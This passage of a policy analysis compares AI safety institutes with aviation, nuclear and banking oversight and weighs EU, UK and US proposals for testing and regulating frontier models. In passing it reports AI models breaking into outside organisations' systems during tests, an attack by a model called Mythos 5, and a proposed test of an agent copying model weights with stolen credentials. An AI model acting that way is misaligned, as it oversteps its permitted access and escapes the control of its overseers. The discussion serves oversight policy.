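The FAA's legal powers didn't help much when its staff didn't know what to ask for. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. An AI institute with a right to see documents could miss important information in the same way, because a company can answer every question truthfully and still not mention its most worrying test. A duty to volunteer important safety findings would work better than a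 right to request them, although somebody would have to define "important".

Having experts inside the regulator wasn't always enough either. The House committee reports that FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. At least one case concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft.

The US transport department's inspector general later made 14 recommendations in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, and the FAA accepted them all. But the inspector general was still unsure whether the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

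The FAA has since tried a more cautious way of delegating a different task, the final check on each finished plane. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that from September 2025 the agency and Boeing alternated weeks doing these checks. In July 2026, after finding that both reached similar results, the FAA let Boeing do all of them for the 737 MAX and the 787. This comparison is better evidence than a company's promise to be careful. However, Boeing's inspectors knew about it, so their standards could slip now that it is over.

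### Investigators who can't regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but can't ground an aircraft or fine a manufacturer, so in that respect it resembles an AI institute more than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does. Its separation from the FAA is valuable because the FAA, as the regulator, may have contributed to the accident. If the FAA alone had investigated the Boeing 737 MAX, it would have been judging its own certification, much as AISI had to judge its own testing after the July incident.

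The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel companies to hand over records and witnesses to testify. It publishes its conclusions even if the manufacturer objects. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, the department can reject the advice but must reply in writing within 90 days. An AI institute has no comparable right to evidence or to a reply, so outsiders can't be sure whether a developer has fixed a flaw.

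Investigators also benefit from flight recorders, which the law requires on airliners. The Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators who led the inquiries into the two MAX crashes used them to work out that MCAS had activated more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second. Without the recorders, they might have had much weaker evidence for deciding whether the pilots or the aircraft were to blame.

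AI investigators have one advantage over air accident investigators, who can't return a crashed plane to the moment before the fault. AISI could rerun Mythos 5 from just before its attack. To do so, it would need the same version of the model and a good record of the model's actions, and the developer currently decides whether AISI gets either.

Accident investigation is also limited because it can begin only after an accident. Aviation partly gets around this by collecting reports of near misses. Pilots can report these to a scheme run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. For an AI failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it happened, near misses would be the only acceptable source of lessons.

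### Inspectors at the plant and examiners in the bank

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. They visit the control room, read operators' logs and watch repairs, so they can notice things that no one would put in a report to the agency. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

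Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors on site and had let the operator delay shutting down the reactor for an inspection. The operator later admitted that employees had given the agency false information.

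Bank examiners have similar access to internal records, and those at the largest banks may work there all year. An evaluator inside an AI company may see much the same kind of material, but the company, unlike a bank, can end the evaluator's access.

The examiners' findings are normally secret, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. Supervisors also don't always act on the findings in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them. Giving an AI institute more access would be of little use if its warnings weren't acted on either.

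Bank stress tests are more public. The Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical severe recession, with unemployment at 10 per cent, for example, and large banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments. The Fed then estimates each bank's losses with its own models and publishes the results by bank. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so everyone knows in advance that a bad result can lead to a higher requirement.

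For years the Fed kept the details of its stress-test models secret so that banks couldn't arrange their portfolios to suit the test. Banks complained that they couldn't see how the Fed reached its results, and in 2025 it proposed publishing the models. AI testers have the same difficulty with their benchmarks, but the Fed's case suggests a reasonable compromise, since it published the scenario and the results even while it kept the models secret.

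### Should the evaluators be public or private?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. Eight are American, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio equipment, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The ninth is the European system for large online platforms. For each, the paper looks at who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

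Governments tended to do more of this work themselves where four things were high: the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Governments also did more in industries with only a few large companies. From these cases they derived a procedure with three steps:

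1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could acquire them. This counts for more when criticality is low or there are many audits to do.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits the first two answers.

A public body should test whether Heron could help someone build a chemical weapon, or appoint someone who can, because the test is highly critical and may require classified knowledge. Checking whether Heron's developer keeps a proper list of risks is more routine, so a private firm could do it under public supervision. Stein and colleagues divide the work the same way for AI in general. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need deep access to a model. They would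 leave most audits of governance and security, along with simpler tests from outside the model, to a supervised private market.

This division is sensible, but the nine cases support it only loosely. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on criticality, market concentration and other factors. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, not far above accounting, to 2.86, higher than any of the nine. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could therefore follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private auditors.

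Stein and colleagues also say that their study describes what governments do but doesn't measure how well it works. This matters because official responsibility for judging evidence is a poor guide to who has seen it. They class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet Boeing's employees had the most important information about MCAS and the FAA didn't.

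Stein and colleagues' estimate of the staff required is similarly rough. The FAA had about 1,800 people on this kind of work, the FDA had about 1,200 medical device reviewers, and 40 people worked on nuclear cybersecurity. Scaling these figures to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue gave a range of 100 to 2,000 people, and they concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds. AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, is at the low end of that range, and the American institute is probably well below it.

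In several industries, including aviation and medical products, regulators first learned by examining companies closely, then wrote standard guidelines, and only later let private auditors take over some of the work. This is a reason for AI safety institutes to keep testing models themselves while the methods are immature. Regulators can also lose what they have learned. A House committee found that too much delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee the company.

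### What the institutes could borrow

An institute could adopt some of these practices under its existing agreements. For example, before an uplift study of Heron, it could agree with the developer that a gain of more than 15 percentage points would call for stronger safeguards. If the study then found a gain of 20 points, the developer could still dispute how well the institute ran it, but would find it harder to argue that the gain was acceptable. The institute and the developer could also take turns running the same hacking tests, as the FAA and Boeing did with their checks. If the results agreed, the institute could leave routine tests to the developer.

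Institutes could test companies' controls much as regulators stress-test banks. An institute might give every developer the same scenario, such as an agent with stolen staff credentials trying to copy a model's weights, and measure how long each company takes to notice and stop it. It could publish the times without revealing how the agent got in. Bank regulators can compare a bank's projected losses with its capital, but there is no established threshold for a safe response time, so the first few rounds would mostly allow comparisons between companies.

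Other practices have to be required by law. A developer with something to hide has little reason to keep full records of its AI agents' actions for investigators, and few companies would fund a regulator voluntarily. Mandatory fees would let an institute grow with the industry, and companies could not stop paying it as they could a supplier. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 figures, Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and its aviation regulator more than 1,000.

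Stationing two inspectors at each of six AI companies would be affordable, since it would take only 12 people. They could find out who can switch off the safeguards and whether anyone reads the alerts. But no one has limits for a language model comparable to the known temperature and pressure limits that an inspector can check at a reactor. The inspectors would therefore be better at noticing a broken procedure than at judging whether a new model was dangerous.

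The power to withdraw a product works for only some AI models. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and a developer can switch off a closed model even faster, but nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

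## Should the institutes have legal powers?

The EU's AI Office, a member of the International Network, can already demand a model from a company and fine the company if it refuses. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank paper, called the office an outlier because no other body in the network was also a regulator.

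### What the EU's AI Office can do

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a "systemic risk", which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. It can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
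- Article 93 lets it tell a developer to meet a neglected duty, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also cover misleading answers and refusals to give access. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, it could face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing evaluators access to Heron. A company faces no fine for refusing access to AISI or CAISI.

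The office used the first of these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency.

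Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office wrote to the two companies because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Some of its questions were about that summer's incidents: the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, probably because it mainly governs models on the European market, while both incidents happened during tests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it doesn't seem to have tried. If the sceptics are right, the office has strong powers over finished products but much weaker ones over research models.

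The Commission's strongest power is to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September it could do in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, it had visibly used only its power to ask questions.

### Can the AI Office produce its own evidence?

The right to demand a model is useful only if somebody can examine it. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about a third of the number of technical specialists at AISI and roughly one person for each company that received a request.

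The office was slow to hire at first. CFG counted more than 104 days after the office's launch without a head of its AI safety unit or a chief scientist. The British institute had recruited experienced researchers from the leading companies by the time it published its first progress report, after 81 days. CFG suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution.

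A small team can still do a lot, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate those models themselves. The office's staff could check Heron's test logs, but building cyber ranges and repeating the tests would be much harder. Outside experts could help, but the office would have to compete for them with AISI, METR and the companies.

### Three British calls for a regulator

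Britain has the opposite problem, with plenty of expertise but no powers. On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms come to light. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group praised AISI's technical work but found it disconnected from regulatory action. So Britain could identify a risk but be unable to prevent it.

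Two months later a committee of MPs and peers also asked for a new regulator, along with a dedicated AI bill, but mostly for other reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses on software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline or recognises faces in public places. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and stop developers from passing liability to customers who are less able to prevent harm. Such a regulator would need evidence about products in use and about bias, which ministers removed from AISI's remit in 2025. AISI's results on hacking and pathogens would be of little help to it.

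The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the broadest case on 18 November, when it listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five concern information. The state has no legal right to test models, no independent check on safety claims, no guaranteed safety evidence before a release and no mandatory incident reports, and whistleblowers lack protection.

The other five are about what to do with information once the state has it. Britain hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, and it has no power to halt a release. Its controls on how companies use models internally and its safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get redress.

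The missing definitions may matter most for AISI's evidence. If AISI found that Heron gave beginners a lot of help with dangerous laboratory work, a regulator with the power to block Heron would still have no agreed standard for deciding whether the help was too much.

The committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator" and that its access to talent and the voluntary cooperation behind its work must be "protected and strengthened". It believes a government accountable to Parliament must decide how much risk is acceptable. This suggests a separate regulator that draws on AISI's findings. The committee also wants criminal penalties for misuse and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and it warns that no single approach will be enough.

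### The government's reply

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and didn't mention AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Labour had come to power a year earlier with a manifesto promise of binding regulation for companies making the most advanced models.

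Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's letter-writing software, because a health regulator understands the harm that a wrong dose in a letter can do. The approach is less suited to a model that can attack company networks, because no regulator supervises the people who would use it to attack them.

Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller defence on 8 July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Narayan said that, as far as the minister knew, no country outside the United States was getting unreleased models because of a statute. Narayan also said that Britain was the only country besides the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The minister credited "state capacity", meaning that companies cooperate because AISI is good at its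 job, and asked why Britain should replace a method that was working. Narayan did not rule out a statute later.

A few companies told CFG's researchers in 2024 that they worked with the British institute, AISI, because it did the best work. But Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. The two claims are compatible, because AISI could have run a serious evaluation and still needed more time or a later version.

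Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous", and in September the White House interrupted it for 17 days. A British law requiring access might not have prevented this, because the American companies would have had to disobey one government or the other.

The minister's case is weaker on what happens after a test. When Maynard pointed out that Britain couldn't stop a release, Narayan agreed, and said that Britain couldn't stop capable Chinese models either. This limits what blocking a release could achieve, but a block could still help. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so holding back a dangerous closed model could give defenders about that long to prepare. The United States might be able to hold one back. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but a criminal abroad could still use it against British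 networks.

After the summer's incidents, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement. An agreement that included the United States and China would help with jurisdiction, since most leading developers are based there. But it could take years, and nothing prevents Britain from giving AISI a right of access in the meantime.

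### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have had to consider whether their institute will survive. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for a president to abolish the institute, but it could still depend on companies' consent. Saxena reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

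Obernolte's more ambitious bill is the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced in July with fellow Republican Scott Franklin and support from the Democrat Lori Trahan. Depending on their size, developers would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A single year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million, far less than the largest European fines.

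Anthropic has been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

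The department could then block the model only if it persuaded a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

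In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators and license them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Hashim also objects to the court procedure. Judges would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. They would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell them to consider the harm of not issuing one. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's would also stop the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or safe models, so only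 Congress could tighten the rules.

Anthropic called the draft's proposals "sensible policies" and said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim concedes that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. There is also a case for involving a court, because a judge would have asked for evidence in June, when the government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 without explaining its concern in detail.

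The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because evaluations test what a model can do. If Heron breaks into seven of ten cyber ranges, that is good evidence that it could help an attacker, but almost no evidence about whether anyone is about to use it for an attack that does $1 billion in damage. An institute could do excellent work and never produce the evidence this law would require. A law that let the government act when a model's dangerous ability passed a threshold set in advance would be a much better fit for the evidence institutes can produce.

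### Four possible designs

These proposals are different combinations of four designs. The entries in the table are judgements about how each design would probably work, because only the first has a long record for frontier AI.

| Design | Candour of companies | Independence of the institute | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Good while relations are good; the company chooses what to share | Weak, because the institute needs the next model | Quick to arrange, but the company sets the length of the test | Strong at AISI; depends on funding |
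| Institute can compel access | Somewhat more guarded, but the company must answer | Stronger, because a harsh report can't cost it access | The law can guarantee a minimum testing period | Much the same, plus lawyers |
| Institute can also block release | Most guarded, because any admission could delay a launch | Free of companies, but it has its own decisions to defend | One body tests and decides; appeals may be slow | Testing and legal work compete for staff |
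| Separate regulator uses the institute's evidence | Depends on what the institute has to pass on | Strongest, because the testers don't make the decision | Handing over the case takes time | Two bodies need people who understand the tests |

The usual argument for voluntary testing, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it, is that legal powers would make companies less candid. An engineer at Heron's developer might now mention to AISI that the filters work badly in some languages. If AISI could delay the launch over such a remark, the company would probably send its lawyers to the next meeting. CFG's 2024 warning that the EU office's two roles might make it harder to win companies' trust was a prediction. Voluntary disclosure has also had disappointing results, such as OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach and the documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

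A right of access would be less likely than a power to block to discourage developers from being candid, because AISI still couldn't delay anything. Its value would depend on what the law specified. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a law would have to define whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. It should also specify the version, the number of days and whether the safeguards are off. Otherwise Heron's developer could comply by handing over the ordinary product the night before launch.

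The government could publicly name developers that refuse access before release, which would need no new powers over companies. Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a Commons committee asked the next government to do this. Publicity would put some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, though probably not on one that is rushing to release.

Even an institute with the strongest legal powers would need rules about conflicts of interest, because those powers wouldn't make it fully independent of industry. In the letter to Narayan, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

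An institute with the power to block releases could block more safe models than dangerous ones, because even fairly good tests produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of the next 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that an institute's tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but also flag 10 per cent of safe ones. The institute would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes.

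A second review by a regulator would help a great deal if its evidence were equally accurate and independent. Of the flagged models, the regulator would confirm about three of the four dangerous ones and wrongly block only about one safe one, though it would also let one more dangerous model through. This is a good reason to separate the regulator from the institute, but only if the regulator does more than read the institute's report. If both rely on the same transcripts, the second review will repeat the first one's errors.

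Separating testing from approval also protects the testing, because an institute that approved Heron in March would be embarrassed to report in June that Heron was dangerous. AISI and aviation's accident investigators don't have this problem, since they don't approve anything.

The drawback is that testing uses up time the regulator needs to decide. If AISI gets Heron 30 days before launch and needs 20 of them for testing, the regulator has ten days left. The law must also settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the launch goes ahead anyway, the company benefits from sending 5,000 pages of documents on the ninth day, when there is no time to read them. If the launch has to wait for approval, a cautious regulator may never approve it. For a closed model, the better rule seems to be to allow the launch unless the regulator objects, and to let the regulator suspend the model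 later. That rule seems unsuitable for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

The best design is probably an institute with a right of access and a separate regulator that can act on its findings. The regulator would need a few technical experts of its own, perhaps on loan from the institute, to be able to question those findings. A country could also build this in stages. The right of access is worth more to Britain than the power to block, because AISI's findings can help British companies defend themselves wherever a model is on sale. The United States and the EU would gain more from a power to block because they have more control over developers or a much larger market, but neither yet has a testing body as large as AISI to advise it on when to use that power.
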